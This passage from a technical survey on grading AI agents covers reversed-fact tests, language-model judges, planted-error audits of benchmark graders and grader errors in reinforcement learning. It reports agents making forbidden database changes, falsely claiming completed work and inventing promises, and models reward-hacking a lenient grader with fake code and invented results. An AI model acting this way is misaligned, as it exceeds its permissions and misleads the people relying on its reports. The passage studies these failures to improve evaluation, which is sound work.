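| Second customer added after the real one | 66.6% | 0% |
| Second customer added before the real one | 10.2% | 23.2% |

These figures come from 13 earlier agents, with 1,131 conversations in each condition. Two newer models, tested on 40 of the tasks, also changed the wrong account in about one conversation in five. Placing the extra record after the real customer is a good control, because the database contains the same record but the tool still returns the right account. The comparison shows that success on these tasks depended heavily on a convenient feature of the original database.

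It is less clear that the original successes were lucky. A success is lucky only if a careful agent could have done better. Here the tool hid the second customer, and in two thirds of the tasks the real customer knew only a name and a zip code, which can't distinguish the accounts. When Zhao and colleagues gave the simulated customer a street address to provide on request, the agents could have asked for it and compared it with the profile. They still changed the wrong account in 25.8% of conversations, which is closer to a skipped check. But the agents had no warning that a second customer existed, so the tool is largely at fault.

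Zhao and colleagues show how much a warning matters in separate tasks, where an agent has to act on a record such as a flight reservation. When one reservation matched, 36 earlier agents acted in 80% of runs on average. When the search showed one reservation but reported that two matched, they still acted in 54%, and when it listed both, in 20%. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra almost always acted when one reservation matched and never when the search counted or listed two. The newest models therefore handle this reversal well when the tool reveals the second match.

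### Limits of reversed-fact pairs

A reversal is fair only if the agent can discover it. Zhao and colleagues prove that if nothing an agent can read differs between two situations, the agent must act equally often in both until it asks its first question. If the expected relation fails for such a pair, the fault may lie in the tools or the test. Before running the agents, a tester should therefore confirm that some permitted look-up or question reveals the changed fact.

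Someone also has to know which facts decide the case, and it's easy to make mistakes when a policy has several exceptions, as in the example of the ticket booked this morning. Careful review can keep the error rate low. An automated process with several checks produced AgentAbstain's pairs, and three people each judged between 94% and 98% of a sample of 100 to be well designed.

An agent may also infer the changed fact from another cue. If economy tickets in the test database are always cheap, an agent could decide by price without reading the ticket class. It would pass every pair, but if an economy and a business-class ticket had similar fares, it would cancel one as readily as the other. Adding cases with an expensive economy ticket and a discounted business-class one would distinguish agents that read the ticket class from those that go by price.

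Developers can train agents on such pairs, as the altered databases in *EnvLunch* show. This is good if the agent learns to check the facts that matter. But if the training pairs always reverse the ticket class, the agent may learn to look up only the class and ignore the booking date. A tester needs to keep some kinds of reversal out of training, because new examples of a familiar kind would not reveal this shortcut.

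Finally, an agent can look up a fact without using it properly. In the AgentAbstain tasks where the reason to stop emerged during the run, 74% of the failures came after a tool response had revealed that reason. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) removed documents one at a time from what a search agent had read and reran the remaining steps. Across 23,322 removals, the median removal did not change the answer's score, the quality of the next search or the number of turns. Some of these documents may have been redundant, but their presence in a trajectory was poor evidence that the agent had relied on them.

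An agent that uses what it reads may still look only for evidence that confirms its plan. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an AppWorld task in which the agent has to turn off the alarms for meetings that coworkers have cancelled by email. One agent checked that its plan agreed with the emails it had found, then went ahead. Another looked for evidence that the plan was wrong and found a third cancellation, whose wording didn't match the original search terms. Only the second agent completed the task. This is one run of each agent, but it shows how a reversed-fact pair could fail to expose an incomplete search. If the tester reversed only a cancellation that the search terms matched, the first agent would respond correctly and still miss the third email.

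## Language models as judges of an agent's process

To reverse a fact, a tester needs a database that can be altered and reset, and a correct end state for every version. Testers usually have neither for a deployed airline agent. When a real customer asks for a cancellation, nobody has worked out in advance what the database should look like afterwards. The usual substitute is a language model that acts as a judge, reading the record of a run and returning a verdict.

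Judges can also apply rules that are hard to turn into code, such as a requirement to get a customer's explicit confirmation. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 policies for a simulated flight-booking agent. Ordinary code could check 16 of them, but the other four initially needed a language model.

### Repeatability and validity

A judge is repeatable if it gives the same verdict each time it reads the same run, and valid if its verdicts match what it is supposed to measure. A repeatable judge may not be valid. For example, a judge that passes every run is perfectly repeatable but can't tell good runs from bad ones.

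Im measured both properties on τ²-bench. Agents running on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini attempted 50 airline and 40 retail tasks. Each agent attempted each task three times in each of four settings, one without safeguards and three with different checks before database changes, for a total of 2,160 runs. A judge, also running on GPT-4.1 mini, read each transcript twice without seeing the policy or the correct answer. Its two verdicts matched each other in 98.2% of runs, but they matched the benchmark grader's verdict in only 56.2%.

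| | Grader passed the run | Grader failed the run |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passed the run | 1,136 | 929 |
| Judge failed the run | 17 | 78 |

The judge passed about 96% of all runs, so both percentages are less impressive than they look. Two random verdicts that were each a pass 96% of the time would match in about 92% of runs. A judge that passed every run would agree with the grader in 53.4% of runs, only three points less than the real judge.

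The grader can be wrong too, so the disagreement alone doesn't show which verdicts to trust. Im and a colleague therefore each labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any automatic verdict. They answered three questions about each run:

- *Task:* did the agent handle the request correctly?
- *Policy:* did it follow the policy?
- *Commitment:* was it right to change the database, or to leave it alone?

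They disagreed on at least one question in 62 runs and settled their disagreements by discussion. On the task question, the judge wrongly passed about 40% of runs and wrongly failed about 2%, after adjustment for how Im had chosen the sample. The same judge would repeat most of these errors if asked again.

### Forbidden database changes

In 11 of the labelled runs, the agent made a database change that it should not have made. In a typical case, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the policy does not allow the agent to cancel, the agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. The judge passed all 11 runs, whether or not it was given the policy. After Im removed a length limit that had cut parts of the longer transcripts, the judge still passed 10 of the 11 without the policy and all 11 with it.

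Im compared the judges with a simple rule that needs no language model. The rule fails a run if the task called for a database change and none occurred, or if a change occurred when the task didn't call for one. The table shows the results on the labelled runs when the judges were given complete transcripts.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Wrong commitment decisions caught (of 53) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
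|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Write-expected rule | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| τ²-bench grader | 0 | 40 | 9 |

The comparison on the 11 forbidden changes is biased towards the rule. The rule takes the answer to its first question from the benchmark's reference solution, which the judges never saw. Im also used that answer to select the 11 runs. A run counted as a forbidden change only if the reference solution contained no change, the agent made one, and the annotators considered the decision wrong, so the rule fails every such run by definition.

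The 53 wrong commitment decisions are a fairer test, and GPT-5.6 Sol caught more of them than the rule did. The rule missed 29, and in 25 of those the task called for a change and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The rule raised fewer false alarms, and its overall agreement with the human labels did not differ significantly from Sol's.

Im suggests that a deployed service could use the rule by specifying, for each type of request, whether a change should occur. This might work for email address updates, but it doesn't work for cancellations, where the answer depends on the ticket and the booking date, which somebody still has to look up.

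When Sol received the policy, it caught all 11 forbidden changes but also failed 40 of the 55 runs that the annotators considered fully correct. Im concludes that the policy made Sol stricter without making it more discriminating, which probably explains most of this result. But the annotators had agreed to count a run as compliant if its final state complied with the policy, even if the agent had made a misstep and corrected it. Some of the 40 runs may therefore contain real breaches of procedure, and finding out how many would require reading Sol's reasons.

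The study provides little evidence about lucky success, because the 11 forbidden changes that the judges missed were wrong outcomes, and the benchmark's own grader also marked all 11 as failures. The careless cancellation in the running example would pass the write-expected rule, since the task called for a change and one occurred.

### Judges and confident agents

Judges pass bad runs partly because they believe what the agent writes. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of 12 judges with expert labels on 1,302 runs by web agents. No judge reached 70% precision, which means that more than 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures. In one run, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart and stopped, but a GPT-4o judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

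The benchmarks' own graders more often made the opposite mistake of failing successful runs. Their precision was 84%, but they passed only 56% of the successful runs, while the GPT-4o judge passed about 80%. This is a good reason to use judges for tasks with many acceptable answers, even if their passes are less reliable.

Advani studied false claims of success. Of 9,876 τ²-bench runs, 1,730 failed, and in 616 of those the agent claimed to have completed something it had not. Advani tested five judges with several prompts on a sample of 295 runs and measured AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true success. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best judge reached 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't raise this maximum. Among failed runs, the judges tended to rate those with confident language as more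 complete than those in which the agent admitted failure.

A simple classifier based on words and short phrases reached 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. If reviewers could read only 10% of the runs, the runs picked by the classifier would contain 72% of the false claims, while those picked by the best judge would contain 13%. The classifier learns how false claims usually sound and doesn't check whether they are true. Its score fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline runs and applied it to retail ones, or the reverse. It can help people choose which runs to read, but it can't replace checking the claim against the database.

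### Flaws behind a correct result

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested whether judges notice a flaw when the result is right. The test used a simulated customer-support desk, with 100 correct runs and 300 runs that each contained one planted fault. In 175 of the faulty runs, the refund or referral to a human was still correct. Some of these are similar to the cancelled booking, such as when the agent refunds the right amount without first checking whether the customer is eligible.

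Im cites this study for the finding that judges detected 45% of flaws when the outcome was correct. That figure comes from one fairly small model, with 14 billion parameters, which saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The model also flagged 33% of the correct runs. For most of the faults, the reply was identical to the one in the correct run, so the judge had no evidence of the fault.

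To separate detection from a general habit of flagging runs, Mohammadi compares each faulty run with the correct run from which it was made:

$$\Delta = \text{share of faulty runs flagged} - \text{share of their correct originals flagged}.$$

A judge that flags everything scores $1 - 1 = 0$. For the faults that left the outcome correct, the reply-only judge scored 0.048, so such a fault raised the chance of a flag by only about five percentage points.

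The same model did much better when Mohammadi gave it every step and told it to check each one. It flagged 77% of the faults with correct outcomes and none of the 100 correct runs. It caught every refund made without the eligibility check. The instruction mattered as well as seeing every step. In a later test, the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, and $\Delta$ for faults that left the reply unchanged fell from 1.00 to 0.69.

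When the outcome was correct, the only faults the step-checking judge missed were promises the agent invented in its final reply. In one run, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records. The judge checked the six steps, found nothing wrong with them and passed the run.

Real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. Mohammadi also let a language model handle 60 support requests. Fixed checks marked 13 of these runs as faulty, but the step-checking judge flagged only six of them. The same model acted as agent and judge, so the judge may have missed the kinds of errors it tends to make as an agent.

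### Finding the mistaken step

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides human labels for 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs, marking each step as correct, neutral or wrong. In one run, the agent accepted a customer's claim without using a tool to verify it, and the annotators marked that step wrong.

In successful τ²-bench runs, 8% of the steps were wrong, or about one per run on average. That doesn't make every success lucky. The agent may have corrected a mistake later, and one mistake can account for several wrong steps, because later steps that depend on it also count as wrong.

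Of 20 models that Fan and colleagues tested as judges, a reasoning version of Gemini 3 Flash did best. It matched the human labels on 81.6% of steps, and in 65.8% of runs it found the first mistake or correctly reported that there was none. High step accuracy is weak evidence that a judge can find mistakes. About 89% of the steps in successful τ²-bench runs were correct, so a judge that labelled every step as correct would score about 89% on those runs. The models also tended to label too many steps as correct.

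Language models did worse as judges on *TRAVERSE*, a collection of 2,518 human-annotated trajectories. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the best of six leading models found the first mistake in under a third of the trajectories.

In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) tested judges on long computer tasks, with a median of 121 steps. They asked people to record themselves carrying out pairs of similar tasks, then swapped the instructions within each pair, so that each recording shows someone competently doing the wrong task. In one, the instruction is to make a logo with a triangle, but the person draws a pentagon, then colours and exports the design correctly.

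The best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools, rejected 90% of the mismatched recordings in the harder part of the benchmark and accepted 72% of the valid ones. It did much worse at identifying harmful side effects, where the agent achieves the goal but also does something unrequested, such as publishing a list of software changes. It both rejected the recording and named the type of mistake in 24.1% of the 232 cases, the highest share of any judge that used tools. It may have rejected many of the others under a different label, so its detection rate could be higher. But a developer who relied on its labels to find harmful side effects would miss most of them.

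### The case for judges

Judges can cover far more runs than people can read. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) examines agent failures across more than 3,100 trajectories, using a judge that the researchers checked against human labels. Judges are also cheap to run. In AgentHorizon, GPT-5.5 cost about $0.40 per recording, while the first human review averaged 1.7 hours.

The models are improving too. Without the policy, GPT-4.1 mini passed 10 of Im's 11 forbidden changes, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed six. Many of the judges in these studies are much older than Sol, and none is among the latest models, so a judge built today would probably make fewer errors than the studies report. The bias towards passing may be more persistent, since it appeared in several studies with different models and tasks.

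Some of the poor results also reflect what the judges were allowed to see. Mohammadi's model improved greatly once it received the steps. In AgentHorizon, GPT-5.5's average accuracy on valid and mismatched recordings rose from 69% to 81% when it could use tools to inspect the recording instead of receiving everything at once. But the same change lowered the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen 3.6 27B, from 78% to 70%.

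An imperfect judge can still be useful for choosing between runs. Fan and colleagues used judges to pick one of eight attempts at questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. They first selected the attempts that a judge labeled successful, then chose among these using the judge's labels for individual steps. Adding the step labels improved the results with all five models tested, in one case raising the share of correct answers from 56.6% to 64.2%. Ranking attempts is easier than deciding whether a particular run was acceptable, because the judge only has to be right more often than the alternative method of choosing.

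### What would make a judge trustworthy

A judge of an agent's process needs the tool calls and responses as well as the conversation. It also needs any outside records that a rule depends on, such as a list of who may read a file. Without this evidence, a better model still has to guess, though its guesses will be more plausible.

Questions put to the judge should be narrow. "Did the customer confirm this cancellation before the agent made it?" is easier to check than "Did the agent behave properly?", especially if the judge must identify the message containing the confirmation. Im recommends turning each clause of a policy into a separate check on events in the trajectory. Ordinary code can check many of these clauses, as it did for 16 of Mishra and colleagues' 20 policies. After a study with human labels, they rescored their results with fixed checks for all 20. The final reply needs its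 own check against the tool responses, since Mohammadi's judge could follow every step correctly and still accept a promise the agent invented.

Developers also need to test the judge on flawed runs and on closely matched correct ones. An eight-billion-parameter judge in Mohammadi's study caught 99% of the faults, but only because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs. People should then label a sample of real runs, including some that the judge passed. Procedure-Aware Evaluation did not include passed runs when it checked its judge.

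If flaws are rare, measuring a judge's false alarm rate takes a large sample of correct runs. Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, only about 55% of the judge's flags would be correct.

A judge that passes these tests may need testing again after an apparently minor update. Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge with the same model on a newer version of the software that runs it, and only 289 of 400 verdicts stayed the same. Taking a majority vote of three verdicts from the step-checking judge cost three times as much as using one and caught no more faults, because the three verdicts usually missed the same ones.

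The reliability of human labels limits how well language-model judges can be evaluated. When Im and the second annotator first judged policy compliance, they agreed on 65% of the runs, and on 74% after discussing the criteria. None of the judges matched the final policy labels better than a rule that called every run compliant. Some of that is due to errors by the judges, but policy text can also be ambiguous. When two careful people read it differently, somebody has to settle what it requires before anyone can say whether a judge's verdict is right.

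## Testing the grader with planted errors

Checking a judge takes human labels, because nobody knows in advance which of its verdicts are right. Many other graders can be checked more easily. A tester can take a run known to be correct, plant an error in it, and see whether the grader detects the error. The idea comes from mutation testing, which programmers have used since the late 1970s to find out how good their tests are.

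### Mutation testing

Mutation testing starts with a program that passes all its tests. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, and plants one small error in each. It then runs the tests on every mutant. If at least one test fails, the mutant is "killed". If none fails, the mutant "survives", which means the tests did not detect its error.

Suppose a program allows cancellation when a booking is at most 24 hours old, and a mutant changes "at most 24" to "less than 24". Tests with bookings that are 3 and 40 hours old pass on both versions, so the mutant survives. A test with a booking exactly 24 hours old kills it.

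Some mutants behave just like the original program, so no test could kill them. Testers call these equivalent mutants, and they can be very common. In *An innovative approach for testing bioinformatics programs using metamorphic testing*, only 9 of the 25 mutants of one program differed from the original in the functions under test, and only 3 of 20 for another. The mutation score therefore leaves them out:

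$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{K}{M - E},$$

where $K$ is the number of mutants killed, $M$ the number of mutants and $E$ the number of equivalent ones. Tests that kill all nine killable mutants of the first program score 100%. Dividing by all 25 would give them 36%.

Other mistakes inflate the score. *GateTruth* (2026), an audit of hardware-design benchmarks, at first counted mutants as killed if they did not compile, although no test had run on them. This affected 96 of the 1,245 mutants. The tests killed 1,105 of the other 1,149, or 96%. The correction reduced the number of tasks that met the required score of 95% from 49 to 46, out of 60.

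### Planting errors in a run

To test a grader, the tester edits a correct run so that it does something wrong, just as one would plant a bug in a program to check its tests. If the edited run still passes, the grader has a gap. The correct run usually comes from the benchmark's reference solution, so the test doesn't need an agent.

A correct run satisfies both the task's postcondition, which requires the requested change to exist with the right values, and its frame condition, which requires everything else to stay unchanged. For the cancelled booking, the postcondition covers the booking and its refund, and the frame condition covers the customer's other bookings and every other customer's records.

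| Run | What is wrong | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The unedited reference run | Nothing | Pass |
| The agent says that it has cancelled the booking but does nothing | Breaks the postcondition | Fail |
| The agent cancels a different booking | Breaks both conditions | Fail |
| The agent cancels the booking and also the return flight | Breaks the frame condition | Fail |
| The agent looks up the booking twice, then cancels it | Nothing | Pass |

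The double look-up is a harmless edit, the counterpart of an equivalent mutant.

The frame condition is harder to check because far more things should stay the same than should change. τ-bench checks it by comparing whole databases, but separate assertions like AppWorld's can miss some unintended changes.

A planted error can also disappear before a run ends, as errors in ordinary programs do. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) altered intermediate values in long desktop tasks and reran the workflows. They kept a task only if at least half of these alterations made a later check fail or changed the final outputs or stored data.

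### Runs whose verdict is known in advance

The simplest tests of a grader are known-answer controls. A run that does nothing must fail, and the reference solution must pass. These controls take almost no effort, but well-known benchmarks have failed them. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested τ-bench with an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent running on GPT-4o passed 35%.

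The grader was arguably right about the end states. In the tasks the empty agent passed, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the database should stay as it is. But the agent left the database unchanged without reading the ticket or the policy, so these passes are closer to lucky successes than to false passes. A designer could require the agent to explain the refusal to the customer, or publish the empty agent's score beside the others.

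Zhu and colleagues treat this as a failure of task validity, the requirement that an agent can solve a task only if it has the ability the task is supposed to measure. They distinguish it from outcome validity, the requirement that a positive verdict shows the task succeeded. SWE-bench Verified falls short on outcome validity because a wrong patch can pass its tests.

The terms "outcome validity" and "task validity" come from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which draws on 17 widely used benchmarks and earlier reports of problems. If a benchmark grades end states, the checklist requires it to accept every state that a successful run could reach and to check irrelevant parts of the state as well as relevant ones. Of the ten benchmarks assessed with the checklist, seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven had flaws in task validity. On the programming benchmark SWE-Lancer, an agent could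 score 100% without completing any tasks.

A set of control runs can be too weak to reveal errors in a grader. A tester can check for this by deleting one of the grader's checks and seeing whether the verdict on any control run changes. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) includes this among the tests that τ²-bench and similar tasks must pass before it relies on their official verdicts. *VerifierBench* (2026) applies the same test to 222 tasks, and its control cases detect all 1,410 planted changes to the graders. This perfect result is partly due to selection, because the benchmark keeps only tasks that pass.

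The planted cases can contain mistakes too. *EnvOS* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, tested its checker on ten held-out cases, and eight gave exactly the expected result. In one of the remaining two, the checker correctly reported an additional problem that the expected answer had omitted. In the other, the software that plants the errors failed.

### Unrequested changes in AppWorld and WorkArena

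Abrich used edited runs to audit the graders of AppWorld and of WorkArena, a set of browser tasks in the business software ServiceNow. The procedure was as follows:

1. Take the reference solution and edit it by hand. The edit omits some of the work, changes a requested value or adds a change that nobody requested.
2. Reset the application and execute the edited run through the benchmark's normal actions.
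3. Inspect the stored data with a separate end-state check, to see whether the planted error took effect.
4. Run the benchmark's own grader. Count a false pass only if the grader passes the run and the end-state check has confirmed the error.

The end-state check matters because an edit may have no effect. An application may simply ignore a repeated request, for example.

The AppWorld audit covered 48 tasks, three variants of each of 16 templates. When Abrich repeated the last write in each reference solution, the tests passed 39 of the 48 runs. In 33 of these, the repetition had not increased the number of writes. Those 33 runs remain unconfirmed because the end-state check counted writes without comparing values. The other six were false passes, covering all three variants of two templates. One is the work-dinner task described earlier, in which a coworker gets the same payment request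 twice. In the other, the agent adds the same song to a queue twice.

With one extra assertion per template, the tests rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs. For the dinner, the assertion requires exactly one new request for each coworker who still owes a share. For the queue, it requires the number of songs to grow by exactly the number requested. The repaired tests also passed 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had passed. In one of those, the agent had started playing music that nobody had asked for, so tests with a count assertion can still miss other errors.

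WorkArena's grader compares the requested fields of a saved form with the required values. To detect changes to other fields, it relies on a flag set by a script in the web page. Submitting the form loads a new page, which usually clears the flag. Abrich paired correct runs with runs that also filled an extra field. The grader, called once after submission, passed both runs in all 36 pairs that produced a valid comparison. Technical problems prevented a valid comparison in another 48 planned pairs.

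The software that runs WorkArena can also call the grader after every step. This caught some but not all of the extra fields.

| Extra field | When the run filled it | Result with a check after every step |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | First | All 12 runs failed |
| Drop-down menu | Last | All 4 runs failed |
| Text, or a link to another record | Last | All 8 runs passed |

The likely reason is that a text field reports a change only when the cursor leaves it. If the run filled that field last, the cursor stayed there until the run submitted the form, and the new page then erased the flag. A modified grader that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs in its test and accepted all 12 correct ones.

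Planted omissions and wrong values produced no false passes in either benchmark. The graders rejected 252 of 261 such runs. In the other nine, the omission made no difference because the field already had the requested value by default. Abrich also submitted correct runs of the wrong task. The hardest of these to catch were 118 one-parameter twins, where the two tasks differ in one detail, such as an amount or a recipient. The graders rejected all 118, which is good evidence that they check the requested details.

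An August 2026 study by Sun, described by Abrich, found a similar pattern by editing saved end states instead of runs. The graders of three tool-use benchmarks (τ²-bench, AppWorld and ToolSandbox) rejected 100 of 110 harmful edits. All ten that passed were unrequested changes in ToolSandbox. The study had no edits of that kind for AppWorld, so its results do not conflict with those for the duplicates.

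These counts don't estimate how often the graders are wrong in practice. Abrich designed the edits after reading the graders' code, which made weak points easier to find. Variants of the same template almost always get the same verdict, so the six duplicates in AppWorld are closer to two findings than to six.

Real agents sometimes repeat a write. Among 249 of AppWorld's published runs that created a payment request, 29 made the same call twice, but none of the 89 passing runs did. These runs come from different tasks than the audited ones, and nine of the 29 failed a test that required exactly one new request, an assertion the dinner task lacks. So there is no evidence yet that duplicates have raised anyone's AppWorld score.

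### A grader that overwrites the database

Chen tested the grading function itself, using τ-bench. Five of the eight checks concern the database:

- Grading a run must not change the database.
- Grading it twice must give the same verdict and leave the same state.
- The verdict must not depend on the order in which the runs are graded.
- If the grader crashes partway, it must restore the database and report the crash.
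- When the conversation has ended, the database must still be as the agent left it.

The remaining three are known-answer controls. A run that does nothing, or that only recites the required strings, must fail. The reference solution must pass, and so must a run that uses an accepted alternative spelling of a required string.

To test these checks, Chen planted seven kinds of defect in the grader. The table shows which check was indispensable for each kind, meaning that without it some version of the defect would have gone undetected.

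| Planted defect | Indispensable check |
|---|---|
| The grader changes the database and never restores it | Do-nothing control |
| It restores the database only if nothing goes wrong | Crash check |
| It restores the database but not the record of actions | None, because several checks overlap |
| Its verdict depends on the order of the runs | Order check |
| It passes every run | Do-nothing control |
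| It ignores the database | Do-nothing control |
| It accepts only one spelling of a required string | Alternative-spelling control |

Chen tested each of the 21 versions of these defects on the retail tasks, the airline tasks and a small artificial domain. The defect demonstrably changed the grader's behaviour in 57 of the 63 combinations, and the checks caught 54 of those. They missed the same version in all three domains, in which the defect conceals the grader's crash and the crash check therefore marks the case as not applicable. The checks raised no false alarms on a repaired grader without planted defects.

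The table's first row shows the real defect that Chen found. τ-bench's reward function doesn't restore the agent's version of the database after replaying the reference solution. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own runner, because the function fingerprints the agent's database before the replay, and the runner uses the verdict without reading the database again.

The error arose because Chen scored each run with a second, separate harness after the conversation had ended. By then the database held the result of the reference solution, so the harness was in effect comparing that result with itself. An agent that only said goodbye would therefore pass the database check.

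Chen had already labelled 4,320 runs in this way. To correct the labels, the study replayed every recorded tool call on a clean database. The replay reproduced all 33,402 recorded tool responses exactly, which is strong evidence that it was faithful. Database passes fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The correction removed 1,244 successes and added none.

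| Agent | Success with the wrong labels | Corrected success |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | About 64% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

Correcting the labels lowered the agents' scores by 24 to 34 points and moved DeepSeek from first place to third. DeepSeek's original lead was too small to be meaningful, and the two best Qwen models are still too close to rank. But the wrong labels had hidden a gap of almost nine points between Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek, which chance would not easily explain. Putting a do-nothing agent through the complete scoring process would have exposed the problem before any of the 4,320 runs.

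An audit that finds no faults means little unless somebody has measured what it can detect. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) presents a checker that compares tools in agent benchmarks with their documented behaviour. In a small artificial domain, the checker missed the fault in 225 of the 229 cases where a fault changed a tool's behaviour. In 119 of the missed cases, no rule covered the fault. In another 86, a rule covered it, but the checker never put the tool into a state that would have revealed it.

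### Mutation scores for programming benchmarks

The tests in a programming benchmark can have an ordinary mutation score. In *Lolbench*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) set 100 tasks in which an agent must implement a written proposal for a large change to existing software. To measure how well the tests catch errors, they created wrong solutions. For each one, they altered one requirement in a proposal, such as a default value, and had a language model change the reference solution to match. They kept 1,688 of these wrong solutions, all of which still passed the tests for existing features.

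The original tests for the new features rejected 1,031 of the wrong solutions (61%). Peng and colleagues then used language models to write 754 more tests, most of them aimed at the wrong solutions that had passed, and the combined tests rejected 1,620 (96%). The 61% is more informative about tests from real projects. The new tests were built to catch these particular wrong solutions, so the 96% makes them look better than they are.

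In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) tested the official check in KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. They planted 10,303 faults in correct kernels and counted only the 7,384 for which they had found a valid input that exposes the fault. The official check, which compares outputs on five random inputs, missed 16.9% of these faults overall and 78.6% of those that affect numerical precision.

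One of its blind spots takes only a little arithmetic. Softmax is an operation that turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. In one KernelBench problem the list has 393,216 entries, so the average share is

$$\frac{1}{393{,}216} \approx 0.0000025.$$

The check's error tolerance is at least 0.01 for each entry, about four thousand times the average share. A kernel that returns only zeros therefore passes, and testing it on more random inputs of the same kind would not change that.

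Du and colleagues used the planted faults to choose better inputs. Two well-chosen inputs per problem caught 98.0% of the faults, compared with 83.1% for the five official ones. When they chose the inputs using half of the faults and tested them on the other half, the inputs caught 94.8%, so most of the improvement was real, although the same may not hold for Lolbench. Inputs that are too harsh can also fail correct code. A published recipe that uses extreme values rejected correct kernels 107 times, so every stricter check needs to be tested on correct solutions too.

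### When the grader supplies the training reward

A lenient grader can do more than distort a score, because developers also use graders in reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a task, the grader gives each one a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. A common method compares each reward $r_i$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its group:

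$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

If two of four attempts pass, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the values of $A_i$ are 1, 1, −1 and −1. If one of the passing runs sent a payment request twice, training reinforces it as strongly as the correct run. If the grader passes all four attempts, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. Abrich points out that three published training methods use a set of AppWorld tasks that includes the work dinner, and all three would give a run with the duplicate request full reward. Training would not teach the model to send duplicates or to stop sending them.

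Some grader errors do more damage than others. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on arithmetic, using a grader that was perfect except for the errors they added.

| Error in the grader | Effect on true performance |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Fails correct answers in a certain format | Slower learning, similar final level |
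| Passes answers that are nearly right | Stops improving too early |
| Passes any answer that contains "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Passes any answer that contains "python" | Falls almost to zero |

The models added "Certainly" and mostly went on calculating correctly. With "python", they learned to replace the arithmetic with something that looked like code, followed by an invented result. The grader's initial error rate did not predict which of these would happen, and performance could collapse even when false passes were very rare at the start.

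Naturally occurring errors may be milder than planted ones. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small model on short Python tasks, rewarding it with either the roughly three original tests per task or about 105 generated ones. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, and nearly half of the undeserved passes went to code that was really wrong. Yet on new tasks the two trained models differed by only 0.2 points. The untrained model already made the same mistakes, and training did not make them more common.

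The two results are compatible. Egashira and colleagues planted errors that a single trick could exploit on every task. In the Python experiment, however, the weak tests mostly accepted different wrong programs on different tasks, so the model had little to learn from them. Zhang's training runs were also short, and larger models might find more to exploit.

Lenient judges can also harm training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with a weak judge reached its best result on a medical benchmark at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger judge, it kept improving. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards, but it does not examine which errors lead to which outcomes, the decisive question in the arithmetic experiments. Agents can also exploit a grader deliberately,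 and editing honest runs will not reveal every exploit.

### The missing look-up as a harmless edit

One more edit to the cancelled booking shows the limit of these methods. If the tester deletes the look-up from the reference run, the result is the careless run, which the grader passes. An end-state check like Abrich's would class this edit as harmless, and the mutation score would exclude it like an equivalent mutant, even though the edited run is a lucky success.

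Similar runs also occur without anyone editing them. *Tracing What Agents Change When Required Information Is Missing* describes τ²-bench airline tasks in which a simulated service fault makes a necessary look-up fail, while the task and the grader stay the same. Agents that tried to work around the fault could still complete the task, but some of their database changes had no visible support in anything they had read.

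A tester can count the deleted look-up as an error only if the grader reads the trajectory and somebody has decided that the policy requires the look-up. A grader that reads only the end state cannot show whether the agent checked the ticket, even if it rejects every planted error, passes every correct run and leaves the database untouched.

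## Ambiguous tasks and correct runs graded as failures

Policies written in ordinary language leave many questions open, sometimes including whether a particular step is required. A grader that accepts only one answer to such a question will fail agents that reasonably chose another. It will also fail correct runs if it accepts only one route to a result that agents can reach in several ways. Stricter grading therefore causes false fails, and it can't settle questions that the specification leaves open.

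### Policies with more than one defensible answer

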